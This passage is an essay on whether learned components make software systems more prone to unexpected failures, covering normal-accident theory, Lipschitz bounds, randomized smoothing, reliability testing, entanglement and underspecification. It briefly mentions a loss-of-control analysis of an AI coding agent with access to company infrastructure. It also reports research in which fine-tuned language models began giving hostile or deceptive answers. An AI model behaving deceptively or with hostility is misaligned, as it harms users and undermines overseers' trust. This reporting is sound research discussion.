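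Much of that has since happened. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses an AI coding agent that works inside a leading AI company, where such agents can alter code and infrastructure. This access strengthens the case for worrying about coupling and interactions between programs. Unlike the change in machine translation, which removed connections by replacing four programs with one network, linking a network to a company's code, servers and payment systems adds connections. Engineers could link conventional software to the same systems, but language models make this tempting because they can handle so many different tasks.

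### Can anyone measure it?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has criticized Perrow's concept for lacking a usable measure. Wolf has tried to measure it in refineries, and Sammarco in programmable mining equipment. For AI, the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) only suggested that similar theories might one day become quantitative.

Counting parts and connections can't establish whether a neural network makes unexpected interactions more likely. Engineers can list the pumps and valves of a refinery, but it is less clear what to count as a part of a network. If they treat the insurer's network as one part, it has the same connections as the rules it replaced, so the score stays the same no matter how the network behaves. If they count its units or parameters, the score becomes enormous, and they could double it by copying units.

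Williams and Yampolskiy ask people to rate coupling and complexity of interaction on scales from 1 to 5, rather than counting. A table then combines broad levels of each into a risk of system accidents. Loose coupling with linear interactions gives a low risk, medium coupling with moderate complexity a medium risk, and tight coupling with complex interactions a catastrophic risk. They rate the movements of a robot vacuum cleaner as medium risk, and separately put the maximum damage at a few hundred dollars. They report in a footnote that a similar robot later became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics, and that this exceeded the harm they had thought possible.

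Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the line between linear and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", since a process that confuses a beginner may look simple to an experienced operator. Their definitions also complicate a comparison with rules. They characterize complex interactions by sudden non-linearities, where a small change in an input can have a disproportionate effect. Perrow instead called interactions linear when they follow an expected sequence. Neural networks are nearly always non-linear in the mathematical sense, so they could get a high complexity score just because "linear" has two meanings. Williams and Yampolskiy also count feedback loops as a sign of tight coupling, whereas Perrow counted them as a sign of complexity.

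Measuring effects would be more promising. The insurer could make the same hundred small changes to both versions of its program, such as adding a field or rewording a form, and count how often they change an output that should have stayed the same. This test would treat rules and networks alike, without requiring anyone to decide how many parts a network has. The result would still depend on which changes the insurer chose, and the test would miss interactions that need two or more unusual events at once.

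### Epistemic accidents

John Downer has proposed that some technological failures have a different cause, the limits of what people know. He calls these failures "epistemic accidents". Engineers have to rely on beliefs about how a technology behaves, and some of those beliefs will be false even if the engineers are careful. On this account, an accident doesn't require many interacting parts, because a single part can behave in a way that nobody yet understands.

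This seems to me a better description of many neural network failures. Image classifiers can do very well on test data and then misclassify a picture after a single pixel changes. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss one explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues, that the classifiers rely on patterns people can't see. These patterns are useful even on new pictures, but a tiny alteration can disrupt them. Training can make a classifier ignore them, but it becomes somewhat less accurate. Testing with random noise may not reveal the weakness, but researchers who search for harmful alterations can find failures that would otherwise be extremely unlikely to turn up.

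One way to tell the two explanations apart is to remove the other parts of the system and see whether the failure remains. A classifier shown the altered picture on its own still misclassifies it, so that failure doesn't depend on an interaction with another component. Bursting does depend on an interaction, because it disappears when the controller is disconnected from the plant. The test is less decisive when an output is harmful only in context. The Ariane 5 measuring unit could also have failed on a test bench, but only if the testers had taken the rocket's flight path into account, so that accident involved both a false belief and an interaction.

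Kroll and colleagues call it a common misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger resulted from inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They accept that parts which work correctly can interact in unforeseen ways, but doubt that this is the main problem in most disasters. One of their AI examples is a program that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not realize that using costs to measure illness had introduced it. Kroll and colleagues blame poor perception of risk, and Downer's term would also fit. Counting the program's interacting parts seems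 unlikely to add to either explanation.

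## The theoretical case for greater predictability

There is also a theoretical argument that neural networks should surprise engineers less often than conventional software does. It starts from a weakness of ordinary programs. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He submitted a set of essays with his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explaining why nobody could ever be confident that this software would work.

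### Why tests of programs do not extrapolate

Parnas compares software with older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe analog devices, so small changes in the input always cause small changes in the output. An engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can therefore use mathematics to rule out what he calls "hidden surprises". Early digital devices jumped from one state to another, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Software also jumps between states, but it has far too many to test.

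The insurer's payment rule has a deliberate jump, since a payment of €999.99 goes out at once and one of €1,000.00 goes to a clerk. Other jumps are accidental, such as the one in the Ariane 5 conversion, which engineers could have tested any number of times below its limit without learning what happened above it. A single wrong bit in a stored number can also cause a jump, such as from 1,000 to 17,384.

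*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that engineers can build a mechanical part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, and then trust it under normal stress, because its behaviour is continuous and a known quantity, such as load, makes failure more likely. Software usually has no such quantity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and it can pass a harsh test and then fail an easy one.

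A typical neural network resembles an analog device much more than rule-based software does. It multiplies and adds numbers and passes the results through simple functions without jumps, so its numerical output varies continuously with its numerical input. A test on one input is therefore evidence about nearby inputs too. This is the best theoretical reason to expect fewer surprises from a network than from rule-based software.

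Parnas drew no such conclusion. He distrusted artificial intelligence, mainly meaning programs that imitate experts' rules of thumb. Their developers added a new rule whenever the existing ones failed to handle a case, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict. He was objecting to patched collections of rules, which are as discontinuous as any other program. But training a neural network also works by correcting errors on examples, and it doesn't produce a design that anyone can read.

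### Graceful degradation

Since the 1980s, researchers have also claimed that neural networks degrade gracefully, meaning that performance declines gradually as inputs or parts get worse. The reasoning is that if an output is the sum of contributions from 1,000 units, and no unit contributes more than 0.2 percent of the total, removing one unit changes the output by at most 0.2 percent. A conventional program may not run if one line is missing.

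Parnas had seen conventional software survive failures in its parts, but only when the likely failures were predictable from experience, rare, and independent of one another. The system also needed spare capacity and deadlines it could miss without lasting harm. A neural network that spreads its work over many units has something like spare capacity, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the work is spread evenly.

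Losing units is rarely the problem in practice, because computers copy a network's parameters exactly. Gradual decline on worse inputs matters more, but it helps with interactions only if something downstream can detect it. If a claim form is badly smudged, the insurer's rules might find no valid date and reject the form, which sends the claim to a clerk. A network might instead return a plausible date that is slightly more likely than usual to be wrong, and the payment rule would proceed as usual. The false readings on Qantas flight 72 were dangerous partly because the measuring unit labelled them as valid.

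### How steep is continuous?

Continuity alone does not limit how fast an output can change. For that, engineers use a Lipschitz bound, named after a nineteenth-century mathematician:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

Here x and y are two inputs, the vertical bars measure distance, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. Suppose a network reads a temperature between 0 and 100 degrees and sets a valve, and L is 2. An engineer tests it at each whole degree, which takes 101 tests. Every other temperature is within half a degree of a tested one, so the valve setting there is within 1 unit of a setting the engineer has seen. The same tests on a rule-based controller would not guarantee anything about its valve setting at an untested temperature such as 50.5 degrees.

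This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. A similar grid for two inputs needs 10,201 tests, and one for ten inputs needs more than 10^20. The guarantee also becomes useless when L is large. If L is a million, changing the input by a thousandth could change the output by a thousand.

Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers, the successive steps of its calculation, gives a bound on L for the whole network, but this bound can be very large. If each of 50 layers can at most double a difference, the product is 2^50, or about 10^15. The true L may be far smaller, because the layers need not all stretch the same difference, but the engineer has no proof of that. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes an image classifier that avoids this problem because no layer can enlarge a difference, so the product stays at 1. If a yes-or-no classifier with a bound of 1 outputs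 "yes" whenever its score is above zero, a score of 3 guarantees that no change in the input smaller than 3 can alter the answer. Hu and colleagues scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million.

Lipschitz bounds have proved harder to achieve for language models, which generally use attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4 percent accuracy of an ordinary model of the same kind required a bound of 10^264. This is only an upper limit, so the actual L may be much smaller, but a bound that large is useless for prediction.

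Even a small L does not prevent jumps in the output if the network has to choose a single answer. Suppose the insurer's network gives March 12 a score of 0.501 and May 3 a score of 0.499. A faint mark on the scanned form shifts each score by 0.002 and reverses their order, so the date jumps by 52 days. If the policy began on April 1, the claim now goes straight to payment instead of to a clerk. The payment rule receives only the date, so the smoothness of the scores does not prevent this error. The insurer could also pass the scores to the rule and have it reject close calls.

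A language model adds two more sources of jumps. Its input consists of words, and a word can't be changed by one percent. It also writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. When two options for an early piece are nearly tied, the choice between them can therefore lead to a completely different answer.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known evidence against the smoothness argument comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, such as images that are misclassified after one pixel is changed. Failing to find a harmful alteration doesn't show that none exists. Many proposed defences seemed to work, but researchers later broke a large number of them with stronger attacks, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

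Such alterations are possible in a continuous function because a picture contains so many numbers. If an adversary shifts each number slightly in the direction that does the most damage to the score, the effects can add up to a large change. Random noise shifts the numbers in all directions, so its effects mostly cancel out. A network can therefore tolerate ordinary blur and graininess but still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes.

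Cohen and colleagues turned this tolerance of noise into a guarantee, with a method called randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to every number in the picture, asks the network to classify the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then provably stays the same for every alteration of total size less than

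R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5, p_A at 0.9 and p_B at 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The proof assumes the worst possible network. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and altering the picture moves the center of the cloud. Since the old and new clouds largely overlap, there is a limit to how much the winning class's share of copies can fall. In the example with two classes, an alteration of size 0.5 could reduce that share from 90 percent to 61 percent at worst, so the class would still win. Smoothing in effect gives the classifier a Lipschitz bound that depends on the noise and not on the network.

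Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With light noise, the smoothed classifier labeled 67 percent of the pictures correctly, and for 49 percent the label was both correct and guaranteed against changes up to a size of 0.5. A guarantee up to 3.0 required four times as much noise, which lowered accuracy to 44 percent, and only 12 percent of the pictures had a label that was both correct and guaranteed to that size.

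These sizes are smaller than they may sound. An alteration of size 1.0 can change 1,000 numbers in the picture by 8 brightness levels out of 255. But a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing all of them by one level has a size of about 1.5. A guarantee up to 1.0 therefore doesn't cover brightening the whole picture by one level, which no one could see, although the classifier would probably handle that change correctly.

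In theory, the guarantee weakens as pictures become more detailed. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) summarizes results that the guaranteed size must shrink in proportion to σ/√d for the classifier to stay accurate, where d is the number of values in the input. Cohen and colleagues were more optimistic, noting that more detailed pictures can also tolerate stronger noise before their content disappears. They also acknowledged that no one can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network. The method estimates them from samples, so each guarantee has a small chance of being false, which more samples can reduce.

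The guarantee has two further limits that matter for unexpected interactions. It ensures that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. It also covers only small changes, and a redesigned form or a burst of mislabelled flight data is a large one. Smoothing is not an advantage of neural networks as such, because the theorem holds whatever program is inside and would apply equally to a complicated set of hand-written rules for classifying pictures. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to generative models, and reports that most methods for verifying a network exactly still work only on models much smaller than those in use.

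### Evidence from failure-free tests

Another way to predict a component's behaviour ignores continuity altogether. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program as a black box that fails on each input with a constant probability p. The probability of no failure in n independent inputs is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test, set this equal to 0.05:

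(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the insurer runs 3,000 claims without a wrong payment, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The calculation is the same for rules and for a network, because it doesn't require knowing how either one works. This is a fairly strong argument against the view that nobody can trust a part without understanding it.

However, the test claims must resemble the ones the insurer will receive, in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. An adversary destroys the match between test claims and real ones by picking the rare inputs that fail.

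The amount of testing needed also becomes impossible for the most dangerous uses. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. Demonstrating it with the 3/n rule takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need 340 years. Fleets of driverless cars also run in parallel, but they collect far fewer hours.

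Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure, and those testing 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini find that an observer who has seen a program run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failure.

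Both papers are about conventional software, so testing can't demonstrate extreme reliability for rules any more than it can for networks. Any difference has to come from other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can expect a million hours without failure only if they more or less expected that before testing. For a small program, people can form such a belief by reading the code or proving something about it. Parnas was unimpressed by this in 1985, when the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Still, a payment rule with three conditions is within that size, unlike a network that reads claims.

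In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the procedure that marks answers right or wrong is reliable. The second seems more serious for learned components. A computer can check a billion tax calculations against the tax rules, but it has no such rules for checking a billion dates of loss.

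### Averages and single cases

Predicting how often a component fails is different from predicting whether it will fail on the next input. Suppose the insurer's network misreads 2 percent of claims, independently of one another. Out of 10,000 claims it will misread about 200, and the number will fall between 173 and 227 in roughly 95 percent of such batches. The 2 percent rate therefore predicts the total very well but gives almost no information about whether the network will misread a particular claim.

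Engineers have long used reliability growth models to forecast how long conventional software will run before its next failure, based on the times between past failures. For a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less.

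Developers of large language models also forecast averages. They train several small models, fit a curve to the average loss, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. An accurate forecast does not show what the larger model will do with a particular claim, because different sets of errors can produce the same average. Even retraining the same model may change which claims it gets wrong.

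The kind of prediction that matters depends on how the next program uses the output. If the insurer adds up a year's claims to decide how much money to hold in reserve, it needs little more than an average, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction. The payment rule, however, receives a single date and pays as if it were correct. Conventional programs mostly use each other's outputs one at a time in this way, as does a flight computer that reacts to a single angle-of-attack reading. Combining answers from several models would help such a program only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

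Parnas's argument leaves out one advantage of hand-written rules. A programmer can trace what they will do with a particular claim, even if their behaviour jumps between neighbouring inputs, but she usually can't do that with a network. The guarantees from smoothing and Lipschitz bounds do apply to single cases, though. An insurer could apply the payment rule only to scanned forms for which the network's answer has a guarantee, and send the rest to a clerk. At the ImageNet rates, many forms would go to the clerk, since even a modest guarantee would have left roughly half the pictures either uncertified or misclassified.

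## Experiments on combining and updating models

Researchers need experiments to find out how often a learned component disrupts the programs around it. They can change one part of a working system and observe the effects on the rest. The most detailed experiment of this kind used a system that captions photographs. Kästner and colleagues contrast this system with the tax program described earlier to show what engineers lose when a component has no specification.

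### What a specification allows

In the tax program, engineers can trace a wrong return to one part by checking each part's output against its specification. A single wrong return for valid data is a bug, so a program that gets 98 percent of returns right is not acceptable. If every part meets its specification, and the specifications fit together, the whole program is correct.

Captions have no such specification. People disagree about which captions are good, and developers use machine learning for captioning because they can't write down what makes a caption right. Even when there is a clear right answer, developers expect a trained model to get it wrong sometimes, so they measure its accuracy.

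Accuracies don't combine the way correctness does. If three parts are each right 95 percent of the time, all three are right together 85 to 95 percent of the time, depending on how often their errors coincide. The whole system's accuracy can be above that range if later parts correct earlier errors, or below it if the parts do worse on each other's output than they did on their own test data.

Correcting one part of the tax program can't spoil a correct return unless another part has an error that cancels the first. For example, if the income part reports cents instead of euros and the deductions part wrongly divides by 100, the return comes out right, and an engineer who corrects only one of the parts makes it wrong. But both parts have to violate the specification for this to happen, and the engineer can find the second violation the same way she found the first. In the captioning system,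 a correction can do harm even when it is much less clear that any other part is at fault.

### The captioning experiment

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) analyzes an image-captioning system with three learned components. A visual detector scores words from a 1,000-word vocabulary based on the photograph. A language model, far simpler than the ones behind today's chatbots, turns those words into 500 likely captions without using the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best match. The developers trained each component separately.

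Nushi and colleagues tested how a better component would affect the whole system without building one. They paid online workers to correct a component's output by hand. For the detector, workers removed objects or activities that weren't in the photograph and added missing ones. The researchers put the corrected list back into the system, ran the remaining components unchanged, and asked workers to rate the new caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5. The experiment covered 1,000 photographs.

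| Output corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the system slightly worse. The number of satisfactory captions fell from 578 to 571, and correcting both activities and objects gave 11 fewer satisfactory captions than correcting objects alone. So at least seven captions went from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, and the true number is probably higher, because improvements in other captions could have offset further losses. Differences this small could partly come from raters changing their minds, but the ratings for language and common sense fell too. The language model also sometimes couldn't form a sensible sentence around a correct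 activity, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office", which could plausibly explain the drop.

On average, the gains from correcting each component otherwise nearly add up. Correcting the three components one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while correcting all three together gained 29.1. The odd interactions show up in particular photographs. One of the averages still surprised the designers, who had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker.

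One photograph showed a cake made of diapers for a baby shower, and the system captioned it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender with a low score of 0.57. The language model had built a sentence around that word, and the sentence ranked only 108th of the 500. The reranker, which had access to the photograph, chose it anyway. All three components contributed, and there is no specification for what a language model should do with a doubtful word, so it is hard to say which was at fault. Because the detector made an error that the other two components simply failed to stop, this example is mainly about the difficulty of diagnosis.

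The other example is closer to what Perrow had in mind. For a photograph of a teddy bear, the detector listed "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard", "glasses" and, wrongly, "computer". The system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers then deleted "computer", and the remaining words all got the full score of 1.0. The new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, although the photograph contained no person.

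The correction had raised the score for "glasses" from 0.63, which probably made the reranker more likely to choose captions that mentioned glasses. The language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as improbable, so it added a person who could plausibly wear them. The detector's list was now perfect, and the language model had produced a likely sentence, as it was designed to. The reranker's choice is harder to justify, because the caption it picked mentions a person who isn't in the image.

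The experiment shows that a better component can make a learned system worse. It doesn't show whether this happens more often than in conventional software, because it didn't include a rule-based captioning system for comparison.

### Entanglement

Engineers at Google had already described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They call it entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers add or remove an input, the weights a model gives to all its other inputs may change. Changing the training algorithm's settings or the choice of training data may have the same effect.

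A model with two inputs is enough to see why. Suppose the insurer predicts the repair cost of water damage from the number of wet rooms, x₁, and the wet area in square metres, x₂:

cost = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Training finds w₁ = 200 and w₂ = 30, so each room adds €200 and each square metre €30. The insurer then stops recording the area and retrains the model on rooms alone. The new weight for rooms is

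w₁′ = w₁ + w₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₁)

The fraction is the average increase in area with each additional room. If that is 10 square metres, the weight for rooms becomes 200 + 30 · 10 = 500, more than double its original value, even though nobody changed it directly.

For a typical claim with two rooms and 20 square metres, both versions predict €1,000. For a single room with 40 square metres, the prediction drops from €1,400 to €500. If a programmer had written the original formula by hand and deleted the area term, the weight for rooms would still be 200, and the formula would predict €400 for the typical claim, which is far too low. Here, entanglement keeps the typical prediction accurate and limits the errors to unusual claims. The insurer's averages therefore change little, which makes the problem harder to notice.

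The formula also shows that the slogan is an exaggeration. If the two inputs were uncorrelated, the fraction would be zero and the weight for rooms would stay at 200. Sculley and colleagues write that "No inputs are ever really independent", which is probably close to true of real data, but a weak correlation shifts the weight only slightly.

Errors can become entangled too. Suppose the program that measures the wet area reads 10 percent too high. A cost model trained on its readings learns a weight of about €27 per square metre, which cancels the error. If someone later corrects the measuring program, the part of the estimate that depends on area comes out about 9 percent too low. Sculley and colleagues warn about silent corrections like this one. They are more dangerous when other teams use the program's output without telling its owner, because the owner then doesn't know whom to warn.

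Their evidence is experience with live systems at Google, and they don't count how often the problems they describe occurred. Some of their examples don't depend on learning. In the most expensive one, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### What happens after an update

Retraining the cost model would solve the insurer's problem with the corrected area readings. Retraining may often prevent cases like the teddy bear too, since Nushi and colleagues didn't retrain the later components after correcting an earlier one. However, in *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after developers retrain them. They observed this in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of camera images.

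A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose one model estimates the distance to a pedestrian and always overestimates it by two metres. A second model trained on these estimates can learn to subtract two metres and give the exact distance. Now suppose a new version of the first model overestimates by one metre half the time and underestimates by one metre the other half, at random. Its errors are half as large, but the second model can't correct them, even after retraining, because nothing in the estimates shows which ones are too high and which are too low.

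*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 14 mostly senior people at Microsoft and 551 replies to a survey of staff there who were interested in AI. It concludes that learned components are harder to keep as separate modules than conventional ones. How well one model works can depend on another even when their code is completely separate, so teams that would normally need only to agree on an interface have to train and maintain their models together. An updated model may also make new mistakes that break components that relied on the old version.

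This supports Nushi and colleagues less than it appears to, because Nushi and Kamar also co-wrote the Microsoft study. The survey covered challenges in people's work and didn't measure interactions. Integrating AI into larger systems was the fifth most common challenge among the least experienced respondents, but ranked 16th and 13th in the two more experienced groups. A category covering the evolution, evaluation and deployment of models rose from 15th to sixth and then fourth. Amershi and colleagues suspect that experienced people get harder jobs. Even so, practice seems to help more with connecting a model to other software than with changing it later.

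One of their examples is out of date. In 2019, they wrote that developers could not yet take a model of English, add a separate model for ordering pizza, and expect the two to work together. A single large language model can now do both. This removes the problem of joining two models, but one update can now affect both the model's English and its pizza ordering.

In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) analysed 3,000 automated systems for training models at Google over four months. Each system trained an average of seven new model versions a day, although most trained about one. At most a quarter of the new versions went into use. About half the systems had automatic checks that could block a new model if its scores weren't good enough. Xin and colleagues also report that models increasingly generate data for other models.

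A check on average scores can easily miss a broken case. Suppose an update raises the accuracy of the insurer's claim reader from 98 to 98.5 percent, so that errors on 10,000 test claims fall from 200 to 150. The update may have corrected 50 claims and broken none. It may also have corrected all 200 and broken 150 others, and the two accuracy figures would be exactly the same. If a clerk has learned to double-check the kinds of claim that the old version misread, the second update is much worse for the insurer, because her checks are now in the wrong place. To find out, the insurer has to compare the two versions claim by claim. (Prompts that worked with an old language model can stop working with a new one in much the same way.)

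Updates that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that improves itself in rounds while in use. The typical run gained for 4 to 10 rounds and then got worse. In one version, the detector accepted seven changes at once in the tenth round, each of which was safe individually. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed, so that it recognized 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes. Ten more rounds did not undo this. Seven changes can form 120 groups of two or more, and checking each change individually tests none of these groups. The same count applies to features in conventional software, such as the telephone services that clashed, but a system that adds such changes to itself without an engineer choosing them is less familiar.

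Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour that seems unrelated to those examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give hostile or deceptive answers to some questions that weren't about code. The earlier formula for retraining suggests that shared parameters make some side effect likely, but it doesn't predict that training on insecure code would lead to hostility. The result is good evidence that training can create unplanned connections within a component, although deliberately teaching a model to write insecure code isn't a routine update.

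### How different is conventional software?

Kästner and colleagues do not think this sets learned components entirely apart. In a shorter version of their article, they write that machine learning "may push us further, but the problems are not fundamentally new". Their tax program is the most favourable case for conventional software. In practice, most specifications are informal descriptions, if anyone has written them down, and they leave out side effects or memory requirements. Engineers still manage because, for most conventional components, they could work out a specification if a dispute arose and use it to decide which part should change.

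Software engineers have also learned to design for interactions they can't foresee. One method is isolation, which limits what components can do to one another. Apps on an Android phone, for example, can't read each other's files and have to communicate through channels that the operating system controls. Learned models are usually well isolated already, since they exchange only messages and don't access each other's parameters.

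Another method is to decide in advance what happens when components produce conflicting outputs. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each output a different speed. If the car always uses the lowest, its designers don't have to anticipate every conflict. The rule works equally well whether the speeds come from hand-written code or neural networks.

Developers can also test for interactions. A WordPress plugin could come with a test that fails whenever another plugin spoils its output. The equivalent for a learned component would be a set of easy cases, such as obvious traffic lights, that the complete system must get right whatever else changes. This test would catch some of the broken cases that don't show up in an average.

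Another part of the reply applies only to learned systems, in which a later component can learn to make up for the errors of earlier ones. The captioning system's reranker might learn to lower the rank of captions that mention a person, if those are often wrong. Programmers would have to discover such a pattern themselves before they could write a rule for it. If the components still don't work well together, developers may be able to train a single network for the whole task. People divide programs into parts because nobody can keep all of a large program in mind at once, but a training algorithm doesn't have that limit. Some entries in the captioning competition used a single model.

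These are good arguments against treating missing specifications as unique to machine learning, but they don't address the teddy bear example. The three components in that system were isolated and passed each other only lists of words and captions. The message that caused the problem went through the permitted channel, was in the right format and, after the correction, was accurate. There is also no caption that is always safest, whereas a low speed usually is. The insurer is in a better position because it can send a claim to a clerk whenever two components disagree about it.

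The insurer's cost model had learned to compensate for a measuring program that read 10 percent too high, so it performed well with that program but badly once someone corrected the error. Engineers create the same problem when they adjust a constant to suit a faulty instrument, but they usually know they have done it and can leave a comment in the code. Training makes such adjustments wherever they reduce the loss, without recording them. Learned components therefore probably tolerate steady input errors better than rules do, but tolerate unannounced improvements worse.

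### Writing specifications for language models

If missing specifications are the main problem, developers could try to supply them. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that doing so would turn the building of language-model systems into an engineering discipline. They distinguish between a statement specification, which describes what a component should do, and a solution specification, which describes how to check its output. In conventional software, a requirements document can serve as the statement specification and a set of tests as the solution specification.

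For the insurer, a statement specification might define the date of loss as the day the damage began, even if nobody noticed until later. Putting that definition in the prompt resolves the case of the pipe that started leaking in March but wasn't noticed until May. A solution specification might require a real calendar date no later than the day the claim arrived. A program can check that requirement, but both the March and May dates would pass.

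Stoica and colleagues give "solve x³ − x = 0" as an example of a task where both kinds of specification are unambiguous, because anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. But this check doesn't detect missing solutions. If a model answers only 0 and 1, both numbers pass even though −1 is also a solution.

Existing tools let a developer make a language model return its answer in a fixed structure, with a date in the date field and a number in the amount field, but Stoica and colleagues point out that such schemes typically describe the output's syntax and not its meaning. For vague requests, they suggest having the model ask a question or state its assumptions. In their example, a user wants the driving time from Venice to Paris, meaning the towns in California and Texas, and gets the flight time between the European cities. If the answer had named the countries, she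 could at least have seen the mistake. The payment rule can't use a list of assumptions, though, so this remedy works best when a person receives the output.

They concede that nearly all specifications outside formal mathematics are somewhat ambiguous, and that the freedom to give vague instructions is one of the main strengths of language models. Sculley and colleagues go further and argue that developers need machine learning exactly where they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. But a learned component can be useful even when the specification is complete, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A program can verify a long mathematical proof line by line even if no hand-written program could have discovered it. Where answers can be checked this way, as with proofs, equations and some kinds of code, a language model could be about as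 safe to build on as conventional software, because the next component would receive only answers that had passed the check.

For captions and dates of loss, the checker would have to be a person or another trained model. Stoica and colleagues describe reward models, which score the answers of other models, as a weak form of solution specification. A learned checker has the same problem as the model it checks, since it also lacks a complete specification and may have learned to compensate for patterns in that model's output. *MedForge-RSI* recommends that the part of a self-improving system that approves changes have a backup and an external check, and be simple enough for people to audit.

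## Experiments on retraining the same model

A learned component can change even when its developers keep the design, the training data and every setting the same. Training normally starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. A second run with another seed produces different parameters. The new model may match the old one on the in-distribution test and still treat other inputs differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, and they consider it a key reason why models fail in real use. (They mean training, not prompts that leave out requirements.)

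### Equal scores, different models

Let F be the set of functions that a network can compute with different parameters, and let R(f) be the risk of a function f, meaning its average loss on new data from the same source as the training data. The near-optimal functions form the set

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest possible risk and ε is a small tolerance. Training is underspecified if it can return many members of F* that behave differently on other data. Statisticians call F* a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When its members give conflicting answers for the same case, researchers speak of predictive multiplicity. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), computing the whole set is generally intractable for a neural network, so experimenters study the members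 that their training runs happen to reach.

Two equations show how this can arise. The insurer's cost model again predicts w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ from the number of wet rooms and the wet area. Suppose that in every past claim each wet room had exactly 10 square metres of wet floor, and that claims with one room cost €500 and claims with two rooms cost €1,000:

w₁ + 10·w₂ = 500

2·w₁ + 20·w₂ = 1,000

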